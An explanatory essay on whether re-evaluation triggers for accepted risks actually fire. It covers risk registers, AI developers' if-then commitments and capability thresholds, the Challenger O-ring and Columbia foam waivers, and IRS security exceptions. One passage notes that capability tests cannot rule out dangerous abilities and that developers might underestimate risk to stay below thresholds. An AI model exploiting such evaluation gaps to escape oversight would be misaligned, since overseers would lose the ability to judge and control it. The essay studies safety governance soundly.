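# Do Re-evaluation Triggers for Accepted Risks Actually Fire?

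## Accepted risks, re-evaluation triggers and what counts as firing

Risk acceptance is the decision to live with a known risk instead of removing it, reducing it or passing it to someone else. Every organisation does this, because removing every hazard would cost more than most activities are worth. A town that builds its flood wall to a certain height accepts the chance of a higher tide, and a bank that lends money accepts that some borrowers may not repay. ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary for risk management, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". A note to the definition, which IADC's *Risk Acceptance* reprints for the drilling industry, adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review.

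People accept a risk based on how likely the harm looks, how bad it would be and what a remedy would cost at the time. Any of these can change while the decision stands, so many organisations write down, when they accept a risk, the condition under which they will look at it again. That condition is a re-evaluation trigger. When it is met, the organisation must carry out a reassessment, which is a fresh examination of the risk that could end in a different decision. A trigger fires when its condition comes true, someone declares that it has, and a reassessment follows in time to matter. Many triggers exist on paper, but it is harder to establish how many of them fire.

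### What a risk register records

Organisations usually record accepted risks in a risk register, which lists each known risk with its owner, the decision and the reason for it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, includes a register template with twelve fields. Four fields identify and rank the risk. Three give its likelihood, its impact and the exposure from combining the two. Three describe the response and its cost. The last two give the risk owner, who answers for the risk, and the risk's current status.

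An organisation can respond to a harmful risk in four ways: accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid it. Accepting a risk means that it is within the level the organisation tolerates and needs no further action "except for monitoring". Quinn and colleagues write that accepted risks still need to be measured, and that a risk approaching the limit of tolerance should trigger a review.

Their template, however, has no field for the condition that would reopen a decision. The date of the next expected assessment belongs in a supplementary document, the risk detail record, which can also hold the assumptions and rationale behind the decision. The template is only an illustration, and organisations can add fields, but a company could fill in all twelve of the template's fields correctly and still have a list of accepted risks that doesn't show when to revisit any of them.

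Writing the condition in advance has two advantages over trusting people to notice when things have changed. First, it lets the people who accept a risk record their assumptions, which their successors may not know. Second, it makes reopening the decision a routine duty, at least on paper. Without a written condition, somebody has to take the awkward step of volunteering to reopen a settled decision, often when doing so would be expensive.

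### Dates, thresholds and events

Suppose a company runs its payroll on an old server whose maker no longer issues security updates. A replacement is expensive, the server sits behind a firewall, and the finance director, as risk owner, accepts the risk. The director could attach any of these conditions:

- a date: look again on 1 March;
- a measured threshold: look again if the firewall blocks more than 200 attempts to reach the server in one week;
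- an event: look again if another company suffers a break-in through the same software.

A date is the easiest trigger to write and to check, but it is not tied to changes in the risk. If the danger doubles the day after an annual review, the date will not trigger another review for almost a year.

A threshold follows the risk more closely if someone has chosen the right quantity and the right level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares the problem to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave, since both require choosing where to draw a line on a continuous scale. The quantity is often a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for the risk itself. Blocked attempts are one example. They count only attackers who failed, so a skilled intruder may not appear among them, but they can rise before any harm occurs. For the same reason, Quinn and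 colleagues prefer counting outside scanning activity, which may precede an attack, to auditing logins, which can only show a breach after it has happened.

An event trigger covers developments that nobody thought to measure, but it depends on someone hearing the news and connecting it with an entry in the risk register, which a predecessor may have written. The finance director may read about the break-in at the other company without knowing which software was at fault.

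### If-then commitments in AI

AI companies use a version of the threshold trigger called the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company says stronger safeguards or new analysis are due. The idea took shape in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, and a week later *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, set out what such policies should contain. In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) named the promises if-then commitments and asked companies to make them detailed and open to independent scrutiny. The main primer is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) by Karnofsky, who had worked with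 METR on the idea and who discloses a marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Karnofsky's main example, a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon may be put into use only if determined users would reliably fail to extract that help, and its developer must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should hold the model back and, if necessary, pause development. Part of the appeal was political, since people can agree on the same condition whether they expect such models soon or never. In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, nine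 of them with capability thresholds. METR and Karnofsky both expected voluntary promises to be insufficient without regulation.

### Five steps from condition to decision

An if-then commitment fixes the response in advance, whereas an ordinary trigger only obliges people to look. Both can fail in the same places. Once the condition has come true in the world, five things have to go right:

1. The condition is clear enough for two readers with the same facts to agree that it holds.
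2. Someone measures whatever the condition refers to, and the measurement shows that it holds.
3. Someone with the authority to do so declares it.
4. The reassessment happens early enough for a new decision to make a difference.
5. The reassessment can change the decision.

A trigger such as "if attacks become serious" leaves far more room for disagreement than "more than 200 blocked attempts in a week", but vague wording can go unnoticed for years. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) explains how this can happen with AI. Early company policies used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" to describe help with weapons. While models did badly on easy tests, nobody had to settle what the phrase meant, because those models were far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, choosing a harder test means choosing where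 the threshold is. Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, so that readers can see what level of ability the words describe.

Even a well-worded trigger can have a detection gap, which exists when the condition has come true but nobody is measuring it, or the measure misses it. For AI models the gap is partly built in. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., as published in *Science* in May 2024) points out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. The paper concludes that decisions of this kind need large safety margins. Karnofsky likewise suggests a buffer, with the commitment taking effect when tests indicate that the dangerous ability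 is relatively near. A wide buffer causes more false alarms, and in 2023 METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising the alarm. After several false alarms, people may be slower to respond to the next alarm.

Someone then has to say that the line has been crossed, and the person best placed to do so often has a reason not to. The finance director who accepted the payroll risk would also have to find the money for a new server. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems (2025)* worried that AI companies may likewise underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Weak measurement makes this easier, because people can honestly interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of carrying on.

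A reassessment must come early enough to leave time for the remedy. If replacing the server takes four months, a review that begins three weeks before the break-in is too late, even if it promptly followed the firewall's count. The alternative is to stop the activity while the remedy is under way, which is why METR made being ready to pause one of the five components of a good policy.

A review can take place on time and still have no effect, because the reviewers may lack the authority to withdraw the acceptance or the organisation may have left itself no alternative. Quinn and colleagues mention that in a US federal agency, one official may be responsible for a system's risks while another is accountable for them. If a review reaches only the official who cannot change the acceptance, it may produce little more than a memo.

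### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a trigger fires, given that its condition has come true, is the product of five conditional probabilities:

P(fires) = P(clear) × P(measured, if clear) × P(declared, if measured) × P(in time, if declared) × P(able to change the decision, if in time)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that every earlier step did. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the trigger fires with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If they are all 0.8, that falls to 0.33. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real organisation, but they show how a process that looks sound at every step can fail four times in ten. For the trigger to fire nine times in ten, each probability must be about 0.98. One weak step also limits the overall probability. With four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.5, it is 0.41, and perfecting the other four raises it only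 to 0.5.

The formula holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. But measuring the steps separately and multiplying the averages can give the wrong result. If half of all organisations never fail at any step and the other half pass each step with probability 0.8, the average at each step is 0.9, which suggests that 59% of triggers fire. The true share is 66%, because successes are concentrated in the organisations that never fail. Multiplying averages can equally overestimate the share. A threshold may be reached just when a project is late and short of money, and people who would readily declare a breach in a drill may hesitate then.

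When a trigger fails, someone may still reopen the decision for an unrelated reason. The organisation may also avoid harm through luck, or through diligence that the written condition did not prompt.

### Four outcomes

Once a condition has come true, its trigger can end in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| On time | A reassessment followed while a different decision was still open and could still make a difference. |
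| Late | A reassessment followed, but after the deadline or with too little time left to act. |
| Missed | No reassessment followed, because nobody noticed the condition or nobody declared it. |
| Overridden | People with authority knew about the condition, but raised, reinterpreted or waived the limit, and the activity went on. |

Only the on-time outcome counts as firing. It does not require a change of course. If the finance director re-examines the payroll server, with money available to replace it, and decides to keep it, the trigger has worked. This can be hard to tell from an override, since the activity continues in both cases. The trigger has fired only if someone re-examined the risk before moving the limit and the answer could have been no. A review whose result everyone knew beforehand is therefore an override, as is a waiver (formal permission to operate although a safety requirement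 remains unmet) granted without fresh analysis.

Some if-then commitments include an override. Karnofsky describes an escape clause that lets a company stop keeping its promises if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Under METR's version, a company that invokes the clause should tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is doing so and that its own work is no longer safe. Outsiders could then see and contest the override.

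### Which cases leave a record

Accident inquiries give the most detailed accounts of how triggers fail, with internal memos and sworn testimony, but they are very poor evidence of how often triggers fail because they begin from a disaster. Suppose that the conditions for 1,000 triggers come true, that 590 fire and 410 fail, and that one failure in a hundred ends in an accident serious enough for an inquiry. The four resulting reports would describe four triggers that failed and none that worked. If 900 of the 1,000 had fired, there would be one report, and it would also describe a failure.

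Audits come closer to a rate because they start from a list, which includes the entries that never caused trouble. Auditors worked this way with accepted computer-security risks at the US tax agency. However, auditors mostly see paperwork. They can establish that a review was eight months overdue, but will have more difficulty establishing that a condition came true without anyone noticing, or that a punctual review had no chance of changing anything. Audits can therefore make the record look better than it is on the steps that leave no documents.

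Organisations seldom publish accounts of their successes, such as a reassessment that led to an early repair and prevented an accident. Companies do announce some successes, but they choose which ones. In AI, there is the further difficulty of vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, a study of twelve companies' published policies, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. Such cases cannot be confidently placed in any of the four rows.

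## The Space Shuttle: O-ring seals, foam strikes and unreviewed waivers

NASA, the US space agency, lost two Space Shuttles in flight, each with a crew of seven. *Challenger* broke up just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003. Before each accident, NASA had recorded the danger as an accepted risk, and its managers had recently had occasions to reconsider it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, published memos, briefing charts and sworn testimony about the first loss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the second. The Columbia board also counted the entries on NASA's whole register, so some of its figures are closer to a rate than those accident inquiries usually provide.

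### The Critical Items List

Shuttle engineers worked out how each component could fail, assumed the worst conditions, and assigned the component to one of five categories. The Rogers Commission lists the categories as follows.

| Category | Effect of failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle if the backup fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission if the backup fails too |
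| 3 | Anything less serious |

A 1977 programme rule required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. The rule exempted the primary structure, the pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, which shielded the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. NASA needed a waiver to fly any other component whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. For each such component, the Critical Items List described the feared failure and its effect, and gave a "rationale for retention", the argument for flying with the part as it stood. The list was in effect a risk register, and each waiver on it was an accepted risk.

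### How the booster joint got its waiver

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel segments. Engineers called the joints between segments field joints. In each one, two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap against burning gas. The first ring took the pressure, the second was the backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. A similar pair sealed the joint between the booster and its nozzle.

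The contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint shut. In 1977 it filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the joint's metal faces bent apart instead. The gap could open far enough for the second O-ring to lose contact. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and also objected to the joint in two memos, in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

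In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as category 1R, meaning that it had a backup, but noted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once pressure in the motor passed 40% of its expected maximum. After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the second ring, and on 17 December they moved the joint to category 1. New evidence had changed a settled judgement, as a re-evaluation trigger should, although this took five years from the first test.

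The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, seven days before the sixth shuttle flight. Two other NASA managers told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied that the waiver was connected to the flight, and remembered the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

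The argument for the waiver partly undermined the joint's reclassification. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one dependable ring cited a test suggesting that the second ring would stay in place after all. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme's manager, had understood that both seals would work except in joints with an unlucky combination of dimensions, but the entry on the Critical Items List contained no such qualification. Most of the problem reports at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the field joint as 1R, and one reporting system did so five weeks after the accident. A manager could therefore conclude from NASA's own paperwork that the joint had a backup.

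### Erosion becomes acceptable

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody had expected the gas to touch the O-rings. No one raised the erosion at the next flight readiness review, the series of meetings that ran from the contractor up to NASA headquarters before each launch, and no one entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

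Erosion reappeared on the tenth flight, in February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a report. Its analysts calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of the ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. The worst predicted damage was therefore about five per cent below the worst damage tested. Marshall concluded in its tracking record that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

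Marshall had a written trigger that covered this situation. A September 1980 memo made every open problem in the four most serious categories a launch constraint until engineers had stopped the problem from recurring or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly. The 1984 entry met neither condition. Its rationale was that more erosion was possible but the rings would survive it. On a plain reading of the memo, the field joint should have been under a constraint from that point. The tracking record for field-joint erosion listed launch constraints as "none" until the accident.

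In April 1984 Headquarters asked Marshall to complete a formal review of the booster seals by 30 May. But the request was labelled "Outside the Flight Readiness Review". An appendix to the Rogers Commission report explains that this meant the next shuttle could fly without an answer. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the full answer came in a briefing on 19 August 1985, more than fourteen months late. By then, shuttles had flown eight times since the deadline.

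One of those flights also provided evidence of a second danger, cold weather. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and soot got past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". One of the middle levels of review received an eighteen-page analysis, but headquarters received only a single chart that did not mention temperature.

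Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring kept contact, at 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The backup ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, so someone could have used these results to set a minimum launch temperature, but nobody did.

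### The launch constraint of July 1985

Two flights later, on 29 April 1985, NASA launched 51-B. (Flight labels did not follow launch order; 51-B was the seventeenth flight and *Challenger*'s last, 51-L, was the twenty-fifth.) Thiokol did not inspect 51-B's left nozzle joint until 25 June, after another shuttle had flown. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and appeared never to have sealed. The backup ring had held, but it had eroded by 0.032 inches, the first erosion found on a backup ring.

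Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. The tracking system recorded it on 10 July 1985, nineteen days before the next launch. The trigger had worked up to this point, because engineers had measured something outside their predictions and the responsible manager had declared it serious while there was still time to act.

Mulloy could also lift the constraint. Someone had handwritten "constraint can be lifted by project manager" on the tracking record, and Mulloy testified that he had ultimate responsibility for lifting it. He lifted it for six flights in a row. The table shows what managers said about the O-rings at the readiness reviews before those flights.

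| Flight | Launch | O-ring report at the reviews | Waiver on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Erosion on 51-B "closed" by a higher-pressure leak test | Yes |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | No damage to nozzle O-rings on 51-F | Yes |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | Erosion on 51-I "within experience base" | Yes |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Performance on 51-J "nominal" | Yes |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion on 61-A "within previously accepted experience" | Yes |
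| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | "No 61-B flight anomalies", though both nozzle joints had eroded | Yes |
| 51-L (*Challenger*) | 28 January 1986 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" | No |

The written reasons for the first waiver were in a tracking record that investigators read out at a Rogers Commission hearing. A leak test would confirm that the second ring was in place. Rings had also survived the loss of 0.125 inches in hot-gas tests, and a mathematical model put the worst possible erosion of the second ring at 0.075 inches. In testimony, Mulloy gave the higher pressure of the leak test as a further reason. Technicians had tested the joint on 51-B with air at 100 pounds per square inch, which the putty alone could hold even if the seal had failed. They now used 200 pounds per square inch, which would blow through the putty and expose a failed seal.

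The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized the model. It was a line drawn through scattered data, and some of the original measurements were twice as high as the line. If the true figure could be double the prediction, the worst case for the second ring was 0.150 inches, more than any ring had survived. Mulloy had not known about the scatter.

The stronger leak test also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the O-rings. The Commission found damage or leakage in nozzle joints on 12% of flights when technicians tested at the original 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100, and 88% at 200. The numbers of flights are small, and NASA changed other things in the same period, including the putty. Still, Mulloy agreed that the test was one cause of the holes and that the holes were the main cause of erosion. In effect, Marshall had accepted more frequent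 damage to the first ring in return for better assurance that the ring was working. That may have been a sensible trade for the nozzle joint, where no backup ring eroded on the six flights that followed, but it could hardly be described as closing the problem.

The tracking system has separate entries lifting the constraint for the next five flights, but the briefings contain little beyond comparisons with earlier missions. Those missions had also suffered erosion, so the damage that the constraint was supposed to address had become part of the standard for an acceptable flight.

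The first waiver was arguably a reassessment, since engineers had run new tests and extended their model. But the decision to fly was already settled by 2 July, when Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as "closed", eight days before the constraint entered the tracking system. The other five waivers look like overrides.

### What a constraint obliged anyone to do

People in the programme disagreed about what a launch constraint required. The 1980 memo required engineers to fix the problem or show that it would not recur. Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant addressing the matter at the readiness review. Rogers, the chairman, asked, "Do you mean think about it?" Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within past experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, thought that a launch could not proceed without "everyone's agreement that the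 problem is under control", but did not know that a formal constraint existed. The Commission described a constraint as arising from an issue serious enough to justify a decision not to launch.

Mulloy's version was by far the easiest to satisfy. A manager could meet it indefinitely by showing a chart before each flight, and erosion, however severe, would not stop a launch if an earlier flight had survived similar erosion.

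NASA's rules also required project offices to report constraints to the programme manager in Houston, but Marshall did not do so. The Rogers Commission found that Arnold Aldrich (the programme manager), Jesse Moore (the headquarters official who chaired the final review) and the launch director had never heard of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Mulloy, however, testified that he had told "everyone". Moore and others at headquarters had heard about the erosion on 51-B, but they did not know that Marshall's own rules had classed it as grounds for holding the shuttle back.

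Headquarters had one good opportunity to reconsider, at a briefing on 19 August 1985 where Thiokol and Marshall went through every known case of O-ring damage. They called the lack of a good backup in the field joint "most critical" and recommended faster work on a remedy, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that the history in that briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, which launched eight days later.

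### How the constraint disappeared

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, although Thiokol's task force had not finished a remedy. Russell had drafted the request. When Rogers asked why anyone would close a problem that engineers were still trying to fix, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more, though their age might have been a reason to escalate them.

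Mulloy and a colleague, Lawrence Wear, testified that they had rejected the request. Staff who ran the tracking system nevertheless entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger*'s launch. The quality representative at the readiness reviews normally reminded managers of open problems, but gave no reminder this time because the system showed none. Mulloy and Wear maintained that the constraint still applied to *Challenger* and that they had waived it. The Commission counted six earlier waivers but found no record of a waiver or a constraint for *Challenger*.

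The clerical error may not have mattered much. Rogers asked Mulloy whether he would have acted differently on the eve of the launch if the constraint had still been listed, and Mulloy said no. The constraint also covered a nozzle joint, where the earlier damage had occurred, but *Challenger* was lost through a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion model had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned the company's vice president of engineering in July 1985 that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the seal held.

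On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees. Marshall's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director did not learn of the argument. The next morning, the joints were at about 31 degrees. The launch director later said that if the written launch criteria had included a 53-degree limit, "we wouldn't have launched".

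The Commission thought the managers could have found the link between cold and O-ring damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63 degrees or below had shown damage, compared with three incidents in twenty flights at 66 degrees or above. In their discussion that night, the managers had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Marshall's director of quality agreed that the pattern "just jumps off the page at you" when the data are assembled properly, which nobody had done.

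### Normalization of deviance

The *Challenger* disaster became the standard example of an organisation getting used to warning signs. Feynman called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", because it treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight could tolerate as much damage or a little more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this process its usual name, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers see something the design didn't predict, analyse it and judge it acceptable, and that judgement becomes the baseline for the next one. After several rounds, a condition that would have alarmed everybody at the outset seems normal, although nobody decided to take such a large risk.

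*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Rogers Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. Vaughan disagreed, arguing that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Waivers and constraints were routine in NASA's procedure, and the people who signed them believed they were documenting an acceptable risk. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers or tightening the reporting rules would have achieved less than the Commission hoped, because the next group would have inherited the same baseline for acceptable risk.

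The documents support Vaughan's account that the limit moved gradually. One commissioner suggested to Mulloy that when erosion exceeded the expected maximum, the criteria for flight rose with it, and Mulloy agreed. But not everyone's standards moved. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 of a "very real fear" of losing a flight. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began an October report on the seal work with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors. When asked whether the warning had gone further, Ebeling replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Vaughan's account explains why the managers with authority felt little alarm, and the Commission's explains why the people who were alarmed could not reach anyone who might have stopped the launch.

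### 3,233 waivers

By 2003 the Critical Items List contained 5,396 entries. The Columbia board found that 4,222 of them were in category 1 or 1R, and that 3,233 of those had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

That makes at least 1,164 accepted risks, each of which could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, that nobody had formally reviewed since about 1993 or earlier. In that time NASA had cut its safety staff, handed much of the work to a single contractor and kept flying an ageing fleet. An engineer who justified a waiver in 1990 might have relied on an inspection that no longer took place.

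The figure is a limited measure of triggers because it does not show how many of the unreviewed waivers had a review date that NASA missed and how many never had one. It also does not show whether the reviews of the other 64% were thorough analyses or only signatures. In 1988, an expert committee found that NASA's reasons for keeping critical parts seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'".

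The totals people quote can differ widely. There were 3,233 waivers, which the board rounds to 3,200 in one place, and a little under 1,200 of them had no recent review. "More than 5,000" is the number of critical items, not waivers. The word "waiver" also covers two kinds of permission, so a count means little unless the kind is specified. The 3,233 were standing permissions to use a design, like the one Weeks signed for the booster joint in 1983. Mulloy's six belong to a separate system, and each allowed one particular flight to launch despite an open problem.

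### The foam strike on STS-112

A piece of foam caused *Columbia*'s fatal damage. The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, including a wedge shaped by hand, called a bipod ramp, at each of the two points where struts held the orbiter's nose to the tank. Foam had come off the tank and hit the orbiter throughout the programme. According to the board, managers came to treat the strikes over 22 years as a maintenance matter, with damage for technicians to patch between flights.

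In October 2002, on mission STS-112, foam from the bipod ramp broke off and struck one of the boosters. NASA had classified the earlier bipod foam losses it knew about as in-flight anomalies, but the programme's control board decided not to classify this one that way. It assigned the tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy, with a due date after the next launch. The due date then slipped until after the planned return of *Columbia*, which flew the mission after that one.

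At the readiness review for the next mission, STS-113, the manager of the tank project restated earlier assessments of foam loss to argue that it was safe to fly. The board found that nobody challenged this argument. Nobody asked why a piece of the ramp had come off. The thermal protection system was on the Critical Items List, and a hazard report dealt specifically with debris strikes, but nobody questioned whether that report was still valid. The board thought the report was useless for making decisions.

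STS-113 flew safely in November. At the review for *Columbia*'s mission, STS-107, the foam strike did not come up. According to the board, this omission was "not technically a violation" of NASA's procedures. The strike was easy to leave off the agenda because it had been treated as an assignment with a future due date rather than a declared anomaly.

The choice of category also affected what anyone could learn later, because NASA's main problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them in-flight anomalies. An engineer who searched it for a trend would have found a fraction of the cases, and the board concluded that this "masks the full extent of the foam debris trends". NASA's definition of "out of family" events, which received special attention, made this worse. It covered events that were outside the expected range or without precedent, so each strike that managers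 accepted made the next one more familiar and less likely to qualify. The database could therefore show fewer strikes while the actual number stayed the same or rose.

Aldrich had described the same fault seventeen years earlier. After *Challenger*, he went through the booster project's anomaly reports and, according to the Rogers Commission, found that the project had never logged O-ring erosion because it did not consider it an anomaly. The system for flagging problems between flights had worked as designed on the information it received.

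*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003. The Columbia board found that 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit the leading edge of the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike, so NASA had about two weeks to assess the damage. The leader of the mission management team asked to see the reasoning that had cleared STS-113 for flight, and conceded in an email that it was "lousy". This was the first sign that anyone senior had examined the argument critically, and NASA had already relied on it for two launches.

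Engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have settled the question. They used a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects it could handle reliably. Their findings took forty minutes to present at one meeting and three minutes at the next, where managers already expected to hear that there was no threat to the flight. Superheated air entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February.

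The Columbia board saw this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA's procedures required the programme to show that a launch was safe, but in practice, once a hazard had become familiar, someone had to show that it was unsafe. The board also found pressure to keep to the construction schedule of the International Space Station, so a manager who reopened the foam question would have risked delaying more than one launch. It discussed the parallel with *Challenger* in a later chapter, under a heading that includes the phrase "the Normalization of Deviance".

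### SUBSAFE and the power to waive

The board looked for organisations that ran comparable risks with better results, and one of its main examples was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding. The Navy set it up in 1963, two months after losing the submarine *Thresher*. Until a submarine had passed an independent recertification, the Navy limited how deep it could dive and how it could manoeuvre. A delayed review therefore kept the submarine restricted for longer, whereas NASA flew the shuttle at full capability while reviews were pending.

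A SUBSAFE programme manager can relax a safety requirement only if two other bodies agree: the organisation with final authority over technical requirements and the one that verifies compliance. This prevents the person who answers for cost and schedule from making the decision alone. The programme grants few exceptions and is relatively free from budget pressure.

At NASA, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint in 1985, judged whether the evidence satisfied it and was responsible for getting the boosters ready on time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much the same arrangement in 2003. The shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety, and it bought the services of safety staff from NASA's centres, so the people who checked its work depended on it for money. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held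 safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters. Before each launch, that official was supposed to independently assess work that included their own.

The evidence makes separate control of waivers a plausible safeguard, but it does not show how much the rule contributed to the Navy's success. The board acknowledged that the organisations differ in size, complexity and mission. Submarine crews also train extensively on past accidents, and the Navy has many similar vessels to learn from, while NASA had a handful of shuttles. The board's only numerical comparison is for a third organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Launches under its scrutiny failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in other ways, including how much the rockets' owners spent on them.

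### What NASA changed

NASA had tried to make its safety staff independent once before. The Rogers Commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, and NASA opened one at headquarters in July 1986. But the safety offices at its field centres continued to get most of their funding from the projects they oversaw. Congress's audit office concluded in 1990 that NASA still "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch, so it could stop a flight by withholding consent. NASA had not acted on this when *Columbia* flew.

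The Columbia board wanted an independent technical authority to take responsibility for the shuttle's requirements and decide on every waiver, with as much say as the programme manager. NASA gave that role to its chief engineer. It also promised to review all the shuttle's waivers, deviations and exceptions before flying again. That one-time review could clear the existing backlog, but the new authority would have to prevent another from building up.

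When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank during the launch and missed the orbiter. In 2002 NASA had flown again within weeks of a foam strike. This time it suspended launches while engineers changed the tank, and the next shuttle did not fly until July 2006.

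## US federal computer security: accepted risks with review dates

Audits of US federal computer security can show how often staff miss a review date, which the Columbia board's count of unreviewed Shuttle waivers cannot. Federal agencies set dates for reviewing the weaknesses they accept in their computer systems, and inspectors general, the government's own auditors, check whether staff keep to them. Some of the most detailed figures concern the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits.

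Review dates are easy to check, but someone still has to notice that one has arrived, start the review and finish it in time for a different decision to help.

### How a federal agency accepts a weakness

Before a federal computer system goes into use, a senior manager called the authorising official must sign a security authorisation. By signing, the official permits the system to run and explicitly accepts the remaining risks. Staff then keep finding weaknesses through scans, tests and annual assessments, and the agency must fix or accept each one.

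Federal law requires the agency to write a plan of action and milestones for a weakness it intends to fix. An IRS plan lists the work needed, a due date and an estimated cost.

To accept a weakness instead of fixing it, the IRS uses a risk-based decision, which is a formal exception to its security policy. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based Decisions* (2014) describes the rules at the time. Only an authorising official could make one, and only if meeting the security requirement was technically or operationally impossible or was not cost-effective. The decision expired after a year, and staff were supposed to renew it or address the weakness before then.

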